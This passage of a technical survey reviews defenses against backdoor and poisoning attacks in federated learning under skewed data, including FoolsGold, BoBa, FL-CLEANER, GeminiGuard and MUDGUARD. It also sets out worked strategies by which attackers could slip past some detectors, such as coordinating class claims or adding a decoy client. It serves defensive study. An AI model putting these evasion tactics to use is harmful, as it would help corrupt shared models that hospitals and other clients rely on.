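- **The stage of training.** Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of skew in a round when the model had almost finished training. In the benchmark, attackers took part throughout. As Ye and colleagues point out, a single missed update can pass the backdoor to every client in the next round, which makes the remaining attackers harder to detect. Noise that can blur one round's backdoor may not keep up with attackers who renew it repeatedly.
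- **The partition.** Nguyen and colleagues sorted clients into ten groups, each with a main class, whereas Dir(0.1) also gives clients very different amounts of data. About one client in ten would have less than a tenth of the average.

The partition can't be the only cause, since Nguyen and colleagues also tried Dirichlet splits with another attack and still stopped the backdoor. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the other two fixed, so it isn't known which matters most. The benchmark more closely matches a server that has to defend a model from the start of training.

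### The same defenses against other attacks

Ye and colleagues used DBA for almost all of their results. They argue that a defense that can't stop such a simple attack will do even worse against advanced ones. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that a defense that stopped DBA would stop other attacks.

*Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing defenses against five backdoor attacks. Four of the defenses are also in the benchmark. The server picked ten of 100 clients per round, 20% of clients were malicious, and attackers tampered with half of their examples. The table gives backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over the five attacks. The label skew column uses the same measure as before.

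| Split | Label skew | FLAME | FLDetector | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 30% of each client's images from one class | 0.4 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Dir(0.3) | 1.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| #C = 2 | 1.6 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 36.1 |
| Added noise | 0 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Quantity skew, α = 0.3 | 0 | 21.0 | 41.5 | 34.5 |

Backdoor accuracy rises with label skew for all three defenses, and quantity skew does at least as much damage as strong label skew. Both patterns broadly support the benchmark.

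For these three defenses, the mild split in the second row did less harm than noise, although Lyu and colleagues write that noise consistently does the least. The noise in this study was much stronger than in the benchmark. Its standard deviation reached about 0.7 on the noisiest client if the stated level is a variance, as the notation suggests. On a dataset of tweets, noise raised FLDetector's average backdoor accuracy from 6.3% to 22.9%, so feature skew isn't always harmless.

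Some results conflict with the benchmark. FLTrust kept backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 19% in every test by Lyu and colleagues, but left it above 92% in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Against DBA at Dir(0.3), FLAME held backdoor accuracy to 10.3%, although the benchmark puts FLAME's boundary at Dir(0.4). The newer benchmark used more attackers and had them tamper with fewer examples, which Ye and colleagues found makes attackers harder to catch. These differences could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it for FLTrust.

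The results also suggest that DBA, though considered an easy attack, can be the hardest for some defenses to stop. At #C = 2, FreqFed's backdoor accuracy was 71.7% under DBA but 17.8% under IBA, which uses an invisible trigger. FLAME did worst in that setting under Neurotoxin, which plants the backdoor in parameters that change little during training. FLAME's backdoor accuracy was 52.1% under Neurotoxin and 18.8% under DBA.

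Small differences in these tables mean little. *Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second comparison by the same team, used the same model, Dir(0.3) split and training settings. FLAME's backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ordinary visible-trigger attack was 14.7% in one paper and 5.1% in the other.

Both papers also promote a new defense that outperforms every rival, often with a backdoor accuracy well below 1%. That is surprisingly low for a model that classifies only about 69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even without a backdoor, such a model would assign about 3.5% of the images from other classes to the attacker's chosen class if its mistakes were spread evenly.

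### Images from different hospitals

Noise and varied handwriting are weak substitutes for the differences in scanners, staining methods and patients between hospitals. *FL-CLEANER* notes that feature skew is hard to simulate when a dataset has no natural division, so most studies combine label and quantity skew.

There is little evidence on how detectors behave when images come from different domains or hospitals. *ATR-Bench* (2025) uses collections that mix visual styles, such as PACS, to measure how well federated models adapt, but its tests with Byzantine clients use CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *BackFed* (2025) tests 21 defenses against 10 backdoor attacks, and its main comparison uses CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. Malkani's study used medical data as it was actually divided between hospitals, but it examined robust averaging rules, not clustering-based detectors.

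One medical experiment suggests that feature skew could matter more than the benchmark indicates. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) divided images of colorectal tissue evenly and at random among ten clients. To imitate faulty equipment, they added artifacts such as blood cells and grease spots to some clients' training images. The artifacts were severe enough to lower the shared model's performance by 50% to 60%.

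Their detector computes each client's average cosine distance to the other clients and compares it with everyone else's. It then ranks the clients by the result and cuts the list at the largest gap. Both this detector and one based on the clustering method of Sattler and colleagues effectively detected the clients whose images had artifacts. These clients were honest and had correct labels, and they differed from the others only in how their images looked.

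The experiment was meant to exclude these clients, which makes sense when their images are ruined. But a hospital that stains its tissue differently could also stand out, and the model might need that hospital's images to work there. The detector also excludes at least one client in each round, even when all ten are sound, because every ranked list has a largest gap. Konstantin and colleagues describe their data as homogeneous and call for tests on heterogeneous datasets.

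*FedGT* (2023) probably excluded honest clients in one experiment. Its server tests clients in groups to find the malicious ones. On ISIC2019, a collection of skin images, some honest clients held data so biased toward one diagnosis that the server may have removed them as malicious. The cause was label skew rather than differences in how the images looked. Removing these clients made the attack less successful than it was against an ideal defense that excludes only the real attackers. In a study that measured only the attack's success, this would have looked like an improvement.

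## When each client holds a single class

Label skew is most extreme when #C = 1, meaning each client has examples of only one class. When Ye and colleagues split CIFAR-10 this way and added attackers who mislabel rare inputs, eight of the nine defenses failed. The exception was FoolsGold, which treats clients that resemble one another as suspicious, whereas most detectors treat them as honest.

The attack comes from *Attack of the Tails* (2020) and needs no added trigger. Attackers collect inputs from the tail of the data distribution, meaning inputs that are each unlikely to occur, and give them a label of their choice. Honest clients rarely hold such inputs, so their training does little to correct the model.

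### A wrong label looks like a right one

Suppose an honest client holds only pictures of trucks, labeled "truck", and a malicious client holds only pictures of an unusual kind of airplane, also labeled "truck". Both train the model to connect their images with a single label. Their updates differ because their images differ, but honest clients' updates differ from one another for the same reason.

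Now suppose the unusual vehicles really were trucks. The second client would have the same images and labels, so it would send the same update. If no other client has similar images, the other updates stay the same too. As in the two-story proof, the server can't use the updates to tell the two cases apart, but here the attackers only need to mislabel some pictures instead of inventing a loss function.

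Ye and colleagues point out that a client with a single class can't judge the labels that other clients give to different images. The attackers' behavior doesn't expose them either, since, according to *RoFL* (2021), they can follow the training protocol honestly apart from using bad data. *RoFL* also found that limiting the length of updates doesn't stop such attackers if they keep taking part, because large models can memorize rare examples.

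Even if the server could reconstruct the images from an update, it would still need a way to recognize a truck. Reconstructing the images would also defeat the purpose of keeping the data on the clients.

In the experiment, the attackers' updates were also very similar, because there were many attackers and they drew their images from the same distribution. The server could use this similarity as a clue, but it shows only that these clients have something in common, not that their labels are wrong.

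### Why attackers scored better than honest clients

With 30 attackers and 70 honest clients spread over ten classes, each class has about seven honest clients, so the attackers outnumber the average honest group by more than four to one. Ye and colleagues found that the shared model learned poorly from the honest clients, whose updates pulled it in different directions, and learned from the attackers instead. This reversed the scores in FLDetector and FLShield.

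FLDetector predicts every client's next gradient from a single estimate of curvature. Suppose that when the shared model changes, each group's gradient shifts by a distance of 1, at right angles to the shifts of all the other groups. If the server predicts the average shift for everyone, the attackers contribute 0.30 of their shift to that average and each honest group contributes 0.07. The prediction errors are:

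- attackers: √(0.70² + 10 × 0.07²) = 0.73
- honest clients: √(0.93² + 9 × 0.07² + 0.30²) = 1.00

The attackers look more predictable because they influence the prediction more. If FLDetector then splits the clients, it removes the higher-scoring cluster, which contains all 70 honest clients. Its TPR and TNR are both 0%.

Zhang and colleagues define a malicious client as one whose update is not the true gradient on its local data. The attackers here do not meet that definition if they compute their gradients correctly from mislabeled images.

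*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) has clients check one another's updates. The server blends several updates into each test model, partly so that the clients who check it, called validators, can't reconstruct anyone's data. Each validator calculates how much the test model lowers the error on each class compared with the previous shared model. The server ranks the test models by their lowest improvement on any class and favors the updates used in the top half.

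If a model trained only on cats raises a validator's error on trucks from 2.0 to 3.0, its score is −1.0. But if the validator is an attacker with airplane images labeled as trucks, a model from other attackers might lower the validator's error from 2.0 to 0.5, for a score of +1.5. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the very low errors that malicious models had on malicious clients' own images.

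Kabir and colleagues included a filter for validators that report false results, but these validators don't have to report false results, because their scores are correct for the data they hold. The design also assumes that attackers' data comes from the same distribution as honest clients' data, which is not true when attackers deliberately choose rare images.

### FoolsGold's opposite premise

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed FoolsGold to stop an attacker who joins under several false identities (sybils). They began with a test in which ten honest clients each held one MNIST digit and the attackers held 1s labeled "7". One attacker made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised this to 96.2%. Only one honest client had correctly labeled 1s, so two attackers could outweigh it. Accuracy on the other nine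 digits fell by just 1.4 percentage points.

FoolsGold's premise is that honest clients differ because their data differs, while attackers resemble one another because they share a goal. It does not exclude clients outright but gives each one a weight:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. These sums are more stable than single updates, which depend on the examples a client happens to draw.
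2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, using the last-layer parameters that matter most to the predictions. It then notes each client's highest similarity to any other client.
3. If client i's highest similarity, vᵢ, is lower than client j's, vⱼ, the server multiplies i's similarity to j by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this "pardoning". It protects an honest client that somewhat resembles an attacker, because the attacker usually resembles other attackers more.
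4. Each client's provisional weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one client has a weight of 1.
5. It replaces each weight u with ln(u/(1 − u)) + 0.5 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Weights below about 0.38 become 0, and weights above about 0.62 become 1.
6. It multiplies each client's update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

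Suppose clients A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C have 0.3, and B and C have 0.2:

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Provisional weight | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

This is the ideal result if A and B are sybils and C is honest. FoolsGold doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, and adding more attackers makes them easier to find. Fung and colleagues report that it effectively stopped 990 sybils that joined ten honest clients.

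### Where the premise fails

The same table applies if A and B are honest hospitals with similar patients and C is a lone attacker. FoolsGold then ignores both hospitals, and only the attacker determines how the model changes.

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold can't distinguish a lone attacker from an honest client. They suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker. In an MNIST test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time, which neither defense could do by itself. But they also note that Multi-Krum tends to remove honest clients when their data is uneven.

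Similarity among honest clients does harm only when some of them are more alike than others. If A, B and C all had similarities of 0.9, each would start with a weight of 0.1, and rescaling would raise all three to 1. But if most hospitals treat a typical mix of patients and one is a specialist, FoolsGold may keep the specialist and discard the rest, while a detector that keeps the largest cluster would do the reverse.

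Fung and colleagues didn't test FoolsGold with honest clients that formed a group of their own, because each class had only one honest client and every honest client had the same proportion of mixed data. When they varied how much data clients had in common, five sybils never succeeded on more than about 1% of the targeted images. But even without a group of honest clients, FoolsGold wrongly penalized an honest client for colluding with the attacker in a single-attacker test on network traffic.

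FoolsGold succeeded in the single-class experiment, but it may also have penalized honest clients. With seven honest clients per class and 25 clients in a round, about 82% of the honest clients would share a round with another honest client of the same class. Their last-layer updates should be similar, so FoolsGold could give many of them little or no weight. Ye and colleagues report backdoor accuracy and TPR for this experiment, but not TNR.

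FoolsGold's results elsewhere depend on how similar the honest clients and the attackers are. The backdoor accuracies in the last three rows come from the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The client descriptions are partly inferred from how each experiment divided the data.

| Test | Honest clients | Attackers | Outcome with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class each, rare mislabeled images | Mostly different | Alike | Attack stopped |
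| Distributed backdoor under label skew | Different | Different | Backdoor accuracy above 92% |
| Reddit | Different | Probably alike | Backdoor accuracy 0% |
| CIFAR-10, divided at random | Alike | Close to the honest clients | Backdoor accuracy 100% |
| IoT traffic | Fairly alike | Close to the honest clients | Backdoor accuracy 100% |

In the fourth test, FoolsGold caught none of the attackers, and main-task accuracy fell to 52.3%, compared with 89.8% without a defense. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to FoolsGold's assumption that honest data is uneven and malicious data is uniform. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold also worked when honest data was evenly divided. The attackers in Fung and colleagues' tests only relabeled images, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used the stealthier constrain-and-scale attack. Attackers can also avoid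 resembling one another.

Whether the server treats the cluster as honest or malicious, it therefore relies on an assumption about data it can't see. Applying both rules wouldn't solve the problem, because the server would then exclude clients that are too different or too similar, and under label skew honest clients can be either.

### What outside information could settle the case

Trusted examples with correct labels can reveal a model's mistakes only if they include the inputs that the attackers chose. Suppose the mislabeled kind of image makes up one in 1,000 images in real use. A random set of 100 trusted images has only about a 10% chance of including at least one, and the server would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related objection to defenses in which clients test the shared model on their own data, because only the attacker knows the trigger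 and honest clients may have no examples that activate it.

A client's history helps detect an attack only if the client's behavior changes, and an attacker can mislabel the same images from the first round onward. Attackers can also switch to a new identity. Kabir and colleagues assume that each fake client leaves after a single attack and that another replaces it.

Proof of identity would address the ambiguity in FoolsGold's table more directly. If the server could verify that A and B were independent hospitals, there would be less reason to suspect that one attacker was running both accounts. Fung and colleagues assume that no such check exists or that the attacker can get around it. Even a reliable check wouldn't reveal that an attacker had taken over a real hospital's computers.

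Verified labels come closest to settling the case. If a fifth of a client's images are mislabeled, as in the benchmark's default setup, an expert who checks 20 of them at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one mislabeled image. But the expert needs access to data that federated learning is meant to keep private, and a dishonest client could show the expert one set of images and train on another. Secure hardware can ensure that a client runs the correct training code, but Fung and colleagues point out that the client can still feed that code bad data. The two checks could work better together if the hardware also confirmed that the client trained on the images the expert examined.

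Information may also arrive after an attack, when someone notices that the model has misclassified an input. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* uses such an input to identify the clients responsible. On CIFAR-10, a version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of the honest clients. The full method, which uses additional information, flagged none.

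## Defenses that do without a single honest cluster

Outside information can be hard or impossible to get, so other designs change how the server uses what it already has. They compare clients only with others that hold similar data, look at how each client's model behaves, train a separate model for each group, or let each client keep part of its model local. Each design replaces at least one of the usual assumptions with a different one.

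### BoBa: comparing clients that hold the same classes

Ning Wang, Shanghao Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced BoBa in *BoBa*, a different paper from Bao and He's *BOBA*. The server first estimates which classes each client holds, so that it can compare a client with others that hold the same ones:

1. The server adds up the changes to each class's last-layer weights, which training raises for the classes a client holds, and marks every class whose total exceeds a threshold.
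2. It forms one cluster per class. A client marked for several classes can join several clusters. The server then removes clients from crowded clusters until the clusters are about equal in size and each client belongs to about the same number of them.
3. Within each cluster, it finds every member's nearest neighbors, half as many as the cluster has members, and gives each neighbor one vote.
4. It adds up each client's votes, K, from all clusters and weights the client's update in proportion to e^K. Scores from earlier rounds also count, but only slightly.

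In the paper's illustration, 12 clients form ten clusters of about six members each, and each client belongs to five clusters. In each cluster, every member casts three votes, so a client receives 15 votes on average.

BoBa allows honest clients to form more than one cluster. It still uses a fixed number of clusters, based on the number of classes, which the server knows. Honest clients with unusual classes can now vote for each other, but those with unusual images benefit less, because a hospital with a rare type of scanner shares its clusters with hospitals that treat the same diseases and have ordinary scanners.

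Weight grows exponentially with votes, so a client with three fewer votes than another gets only a twentieth of its weight. Honest clients at the edge of their clusters therefore have little influence even when nobody attacks. The server also leaves out any client that scored below the median in the previous round, and some of these must be honest if most clients are.

In tests of four attacks on three image datasets, BoBa kept backdoor accuracy at or below 0.9% in all 12 combinations. Krum did worse than plain averaging in nine of the 12. Without an attack, BoBa reached 72.0% main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.1% for plain averaging.

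These tests were fairly easy. Only five of the 50 clients were malicious and the server picked ten per round, so about three-quarters of rounds included at most one attacker. The skew was also mild. By default, 60% of the data was divided evenly among the clients, and the rest was sorted by class and cut into 1,000 pieces, with 20 going to each client. Even if all the data were sorted, cut and assigned at random this way, a client would hold about nine of the ten classes. Its label skew would be about 0.5 by the measure used for the benchmark splits, compared with 0.9 for Dir(0.5).

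### What happens if a client misleads BoBa

The server infers a client's classes from an update that the client controls. Ning Wang and colleagues measured this inference separately and found it 89% to 96% accurate at the lowest level of skew they tested and perfect at the others. They gave the detector the true class information in all further experiments.

The BoBa paper tested attackers who convinced the server that they held every class. This gained the attackers nothing, because BoBa limits how many clusters a client can join.

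Attackers could do better by claiming fewer classes and all claiming the same ones. Suppose that the attackers among the 12 clients in the illustration all claim the same five classes. They then share the same five clusters of six. If attackers' updates are closest to each other, honest updates are closest to each other and votes are spread evenly within each group, the result is:

| Attackers among 12 clients | Attackers in each of their clusters | Votes per attacker | Votes per honest client | Attackers' share of the weight |
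|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 15 | 15 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 20 | 12.5 | Over 99% |

With three attackers, BoBa has the same effect as plain averaging. With four, the attackers control the model, although two thirds of all clients are honest. They can join the cluster without faking anything, by collecting examples of the five classes and training on them. BoBa therefore needs an honest majority in each cluster that attackers can join. In the experiments, it worked well as long as fewer than 30% of clients were malicious.

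### FL-CLEANER: looking for a gap in the scores

*FL-CLEANER* gives each client a single score instead of clustering the updates. The server trains its own copy of the model on a few hundred labeled images, records the model's internal activations, and trains a second network to reproduce them. In each round, the server runs the same images through every client's model and scores the client by the second network's error in reproducing that model's activations. A malicious model should produce activations unlike those the second network was trained on, and so a large error.

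To decide whom to exclude, the server sorts the clients by error and accepts the one with the lowest. It then accepts the next client if the gap between their errors is at most

δ = 0.3 × (highest error − lowest error)

It continues up the list until it reaches a larger gap, then blocks every client beyond that gap. If there is no such gap, it keeps all clients.

The method drops the fixed-count assumption. Honest updates can be far apart, but honest clients' errors must form an unbroken series that starts with the lowest error. The method still needs an honest majority, because the server subtracts the geometric median of all clients' activations before it calculates the errors.

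Since δ depends on the highest error, one extreme client can change who else gets in. Suppose that ordinary honest clients have errors spread evenly from 1 to 2:

| Other clients | δ | Clients blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attackers at 4 | 0.9 | The attackers |
| Backdoor attackers at 4 and one decoy at 20 | 5.7 | Only the decoy |
| An honest minority at 4 | 0.9 | The honest minority |

In the second row, the attacker sacrifices one client to get the others accepted. The paper's experiments didn't test this because they ran one attack at a time. In the third row, the server makes the same mistake as a two-cluster detector.

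The FL-CLEANER experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30 malicious clients out of 100. In the harder split, each client held two classes and clients had different amounts of data. FL-CLEANER blocked every malicious client under four attacks that aimed to ruin the model. It blocked no honest clients during these attacks and fewer than 1% when nobody attacked. Blocking so few honest clients is an excellent result for such uneven data, although the attacks were simple, such as reversing an update's sign or replacing it with a constant.

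The evidence on backdoors is more limited. Attackers struggled to plant a backdoor when clients held only two classes, so the paper reports backdoor results only for Dir(1), where label skew is about 0.7. Even there, two of the four attacks reached less than 10% backdoor accuracy without any defense. Against the other two, FL-CLEANER lowered backdoor accuracy from 95.4% to 0.2% and from 100% to 0.3%.

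### GeminiGuard: several clusters, then one average

GeminiGuard is the defense that Lyu and colleagues introduced in *Two Heads Are Better than One*. It can keep more than one cluster:

1. The server describes each client by its model's parameters, its total cosine similarity to the other clients and its total distance from them.
2. It runs k-means with several values of k and picks the best by silhouette coefficient, which compares each client's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one.
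3. It removes every client that is further than a set distance from all cluster centers.
4. It runs about 50 trusted examples through each remaining model and measures how much the activations differ between every pair of clients.
5. It weights each update by a trust score, which falls as the client's average difference from the others rises.

The first three steps drop the fixed-count and single-cluster assumptions, so an honest minority can be kept as its own cluster. A tight group of attackers can also be kept, since its members are all close to their own center. Step 3 mainly removes clients that resemble no others, whether or not they are honest.

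The remaining protection comes from the trust score, which again favors typical clients. In the following example, two clients in the same honest group differ by 1, and the attackers are identical. Attackers differ from the honest majority by 2, and the honest minority differs from everyone else by 3.

| Clients | Average difference from the other nine |
|---|---|
| 5 in the honest majority | 16/9, or 1.8 |
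| 3 malicious | 16/9, or 1.8 |
| 2 in the honest minority | 25/9, or 2.8 |

The server trusts the attackers as much as the majority because the attackers' closeness to one another offsets their distance from everyone else. It trusts the honest minority least. How much influence that minority loses depends on a setting that controls how strongly the server reacts to differences. Lyu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of all clients are malicious.

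With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, GeminiGuard kept backdoor accuracy between 0.18% and 0.59% under five attacks, which is again surprisingly low for a model that misclassifies so many ordinary images. Under three attacks meant to ruin the model, main-task accuracy was at least 62.5%, compared with 63.2% without an attack. The trusted examples didn't have to come from the same dataset, since using CIFAR-100 images instead of CIFAR-10 raised backdoor accuracy under one attack only from 0.22% to 0.47%.

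### A separate model for each group

A server that trains several models can keep every cluster without deciding which one is honest. Sattler and colleagues designed clustered federated learning for honest clients whose data no single model can fit:

1. All clients train one model until the average update is close to zero.
2. The server checks whether any client's own update is still large. If none is, one model suits everyone and the process stops.
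3. Otherwise, the server splits the clients into two groups so that the highest cosine similarity between clients in different groups is as low as possible.
4. Each group continues training its own copy of the model, and the server repeats the check within each group.

In one test, 20 clients formed four groups, and each group shuffled the CIFAR-10 class labels differently. The shared model's accuracy stopped rising at about 20%. After the server had split the clients three times, each group had its own model and accuracy was close to 60%. Each client needed about 500 images for the server to split them correctly on CIFAR-10, but only about 20 on MNIST.

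The check in step 2 prevents unnecessary splits. When one client held the digits 0 to 4 and another held 5 to 9, both clients' updates shrank toward zero, because one model can learn all ten digits. An honest client with unusual classes therefore keeps contributing to the shared model.

The same check makes the method a poor defense against backdoors. A model can classify ordinary images correctly and still give the attacker's answer on images that contain the trigger. Such a model suits both honest clients and attackers, so everyone's updates shrink and the server doesn't split the clients. If it splits them for another reason, each new model starts as a copy of the shared one, including any backdoor already in it. Sattler and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers.

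### MUDGUARD: separating clients in every round

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MUDGUARD*, apply the idea to servers where most clients may be malicious. Their method groups clients in every round instead of waiting for training to settle:

1. Each client adds noise to its gradient for privacy and keeps only the sign of each entry. It divides the result among several servers in such a way that a minority of them can't reconstruct it.
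2. The servers calculate the similarity between every pair of clients and describe each client by its list of similarities.
3. They run DBSCAN on these lists with a fixed radius.
4. They average the updates within each cluster and send the result only to that cluster's members.

MUDGUARD drops the honest-majority assumption and doesn't fix the number of clusters. It assumes that malicious updates differ enough from honest ones to fall into separate clusters. The attackers also get a model, but only they use it. Wang and colleagues prove that a clustering radius below √2 separates honest from malicious updates if both follow normal distributions. They exclude malicious clients that behave honestly, arguing that these would only improve the model.

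In the test with the strongest skew, each MNIST client had a main class that made up about 90% of its data, for a label skew of 1.6. With 60 malicious clients out of 100, accuracy was between 68.2% and 72.0% under seven attacks, compared with 70.9% when the 40 honest clients trained alone. Backdoor accuracy was at most 6% in this test and at most 9.3% with 90 malicious clients and milder skew.

Skew reduced accuracy far more than the attackers did, since accuracy without attackers was 97.7% when the main class made up half of each client's data. The results suggest that the 40 honest clients mostly stayed in one cluster. If they had split by main class, each model would have learned from about four clients and probably done much worse on a test set with all ten digits. The experiment shows that MUDGUARD can isolate a malicious majority, but provides little evidence of how it handles several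 honest groups.

Attackers who mislabeled rare inputs were harder to isolate. On CIFAR-10 with moderate skew, the true positive and true negative rates were both about 83%. The encryption also doubled the training time per round on that dataset and increased communication almost eightfold compared with ordinary federated learning.

### When 17 percent of clients are a majority

Training a separate model for each group protects the other groups from an attack on one, but it makes each group easier to take over. If 100 honest clients form five groups of 20, and 21 attackers send updates similar enough to join one group, the attackers make up 17% of all clients (21/121) but 51% of that group (21/41).

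| Model | Malicious share of the average | Honest clients who use the model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 17% | 100 |
| Model of the group the attackers joined | 51% | 20 |
| Models of the other four groups | 0% | 80 |

The attack now reaches only a fifth of the honest clients, but it has three times as much influence on them. A robust rule within the group can't prevent this, because if the 21 attackers send identical updates, the coordinate-wise median of the group's 41 updates is the update they sent. In the shared model, the same 21 clients could only shift the median within the range of honest values.

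In general, attackers who can choose which group to join only have to outnumber the smallest one. If one group consists of five specialist hospitals, six attackers are enough, however large the other groups are. If the groups are equal in size and each contains a share p of the honest clients, attackers have to exceed p/(1 + p) of all clients, the same limit as for a detector that keeps the largest cluster. With five groups, that limit is one sixth.

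To join a group, an attacker must send updates that resemble those of its members, which limits how much damage each attacker can do. This limit can be loose, as Li, Ngai and Voigt showed with an attack they designed against their own clustering rule. In clustered federated learning, an attacker can also join late and choose its group. The server assigns a newcomer to the group whose earlier updates are most like the newcomer's, so the attacker can first train on data similar to that group's.

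Dividing clients into groups also increases the random error in each model's average update, even when nobody attacks. In the example, each model learns from 20 honest clients instead of 100, so this error is √5, or about 2.2, times as large.

### A personal output layer for each client

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, change what the clients have to agree on. All clients share the layers that extract features from the input, but each client has its own output layer, which it never sends to the server. A round works as follows:

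1. The server sends the shared layers to the clients.
2. Each client fits its output layer to one batch of its data.
3. Using a second batch, it calculates the gradient for the shared layers and sends a running average of its recent gradients.
4. The server combines these with a robust rule, such as nearest-neighbor mixing followed by Krum, and updates the shared layers.

A small example shows why this can bring honest updates closer together. Suppose a model predicts a number from two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For one group of clients the right answer is 2(x₁ + 3x₂), and for another group of the same size it is −2(x₁ + 3x₂). No single model can fit both groups, and the one with the lowest average error always predicts 0.

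Now suppose the clients share the feature x₁ + bx₂ and each multiplies it by a personal number. If b is currently 2, the best multiplier is 2.8 for the first group and −2.8 for the second. The gradient for b is −2.24 in both groups, because the multiplier enters it twice and its sign cancels. Both groups therefore send the server the same update, which raises b, even though their correct answers are opposites.

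Toso and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, as long as one set of shared features allows every honest client to fit its own data. For a single shared model, the guarantees for robust rules leave an error of up to κG²/(1 − κB²), however long training lasts and however much data clients have. The new bound has no such term. Simplified, it limits the average squared gradient after T rounds to the order of

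A/√T + κσ² × (d₁/(τ(n − f)) + d₂/τ)

Here A combines the starting error and the noise in the gradients, σ² is the noise in the labels, τ is the number of examples per batch, and d₁ and d₂ measure the size of the model. Every term in the bound shrinks with more rounds or more data. However, d₂ is at least the number of parameters in the shared layers. Unless the labels have very little noise, the bound is therefore useful only if clients have far more examples than those layers have parameters.

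The result still requires an honest majority (f < n/2), and it also requires κ to stay below a value that depends on the problem. Since κ grows with the share of attackers, a bare majority of honest clients may not be enough. Toso and colleagues leave open whether the bound on κ is necessary. They also assume that training starts close to the right shared features.

The earlier limit of 1/(2 + B²) still applies to a single shared model. The new method avoids it by having a different goal, which suits a hospital that only needs good predictions for its own patients but not a client that wants to recognize diseases it has never seen, because that client's output layer has no examples of them to learn from. An honest minority may also need features that no other client uses, in which case its gradients would again differ from the majority's and a robust rule could ignore them.

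In the experiments, each CIFAR-10 client held two classes, and each round had 50 honest clients and five attackers. Under the mimic attack, with mixing and Krum, accuracy on clients' own test data rose from 46.4% with a shared model to 88.5% with personal output layers. Part of this gain comes from an easier task, because a personal output layer only has to tell two classes apart, while the shared model chooses among ten. On FEMNIST, where clients hold many classes, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 92.4%, and it stayed near 90% with only ten honest clients and five attackers per round. Neither of the two attacks tested was a backdoor, so it is unclear whether attackers could plant one in the shared layers.

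### How the designs compare

| Design | Assumption dropped | Assumption added | Data or trust required | Strongest skew tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoBa | One honest cluster | Honest majority in each class cluster | None by default; some versions use 60 clean images | Label skew of at most about 0.5 |
| FL-CLEANER | Known number of clusters; honest updates close together | No large gap between honest clients' errors | 250 to 500 labeled images | #C = 2 with uneven amounts of data; Dir(1) for backdoors |
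| GeminiGuard | One honest cluster; known number of clusters | Honest clients have typical activations | About 50 clean examples | #C = 2 |
| Clustered federated learning | One honest cluster; largest cluster is honest | Attackers' data conflicts with honest data | None | Four groups with conflicting labels, no attackers |
| MUDGUARD | Honest majority | Malicious updates don't join honest clusters | Several servers, most of them honest | 90% of each client's data from one class |
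| Personal output layers | One model fits all honest clients | Shared features suit all honest clients | None, but fewer than half of clients malicious | #C = 2 |

For five of the six designs, all of these results come from the teams that proposed them. The exception is clustered federated learning. Konstantin and colleagues used its clustering method in their tests on tissue images, but to find and exclude clients rather than to give each group its own model.

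None of the six papers compares its design with any of the others. Three researchers worked on both BoBa and GeminiGuard, but BoBa is not among the nine defenses they tested alongside GeminiGuard.
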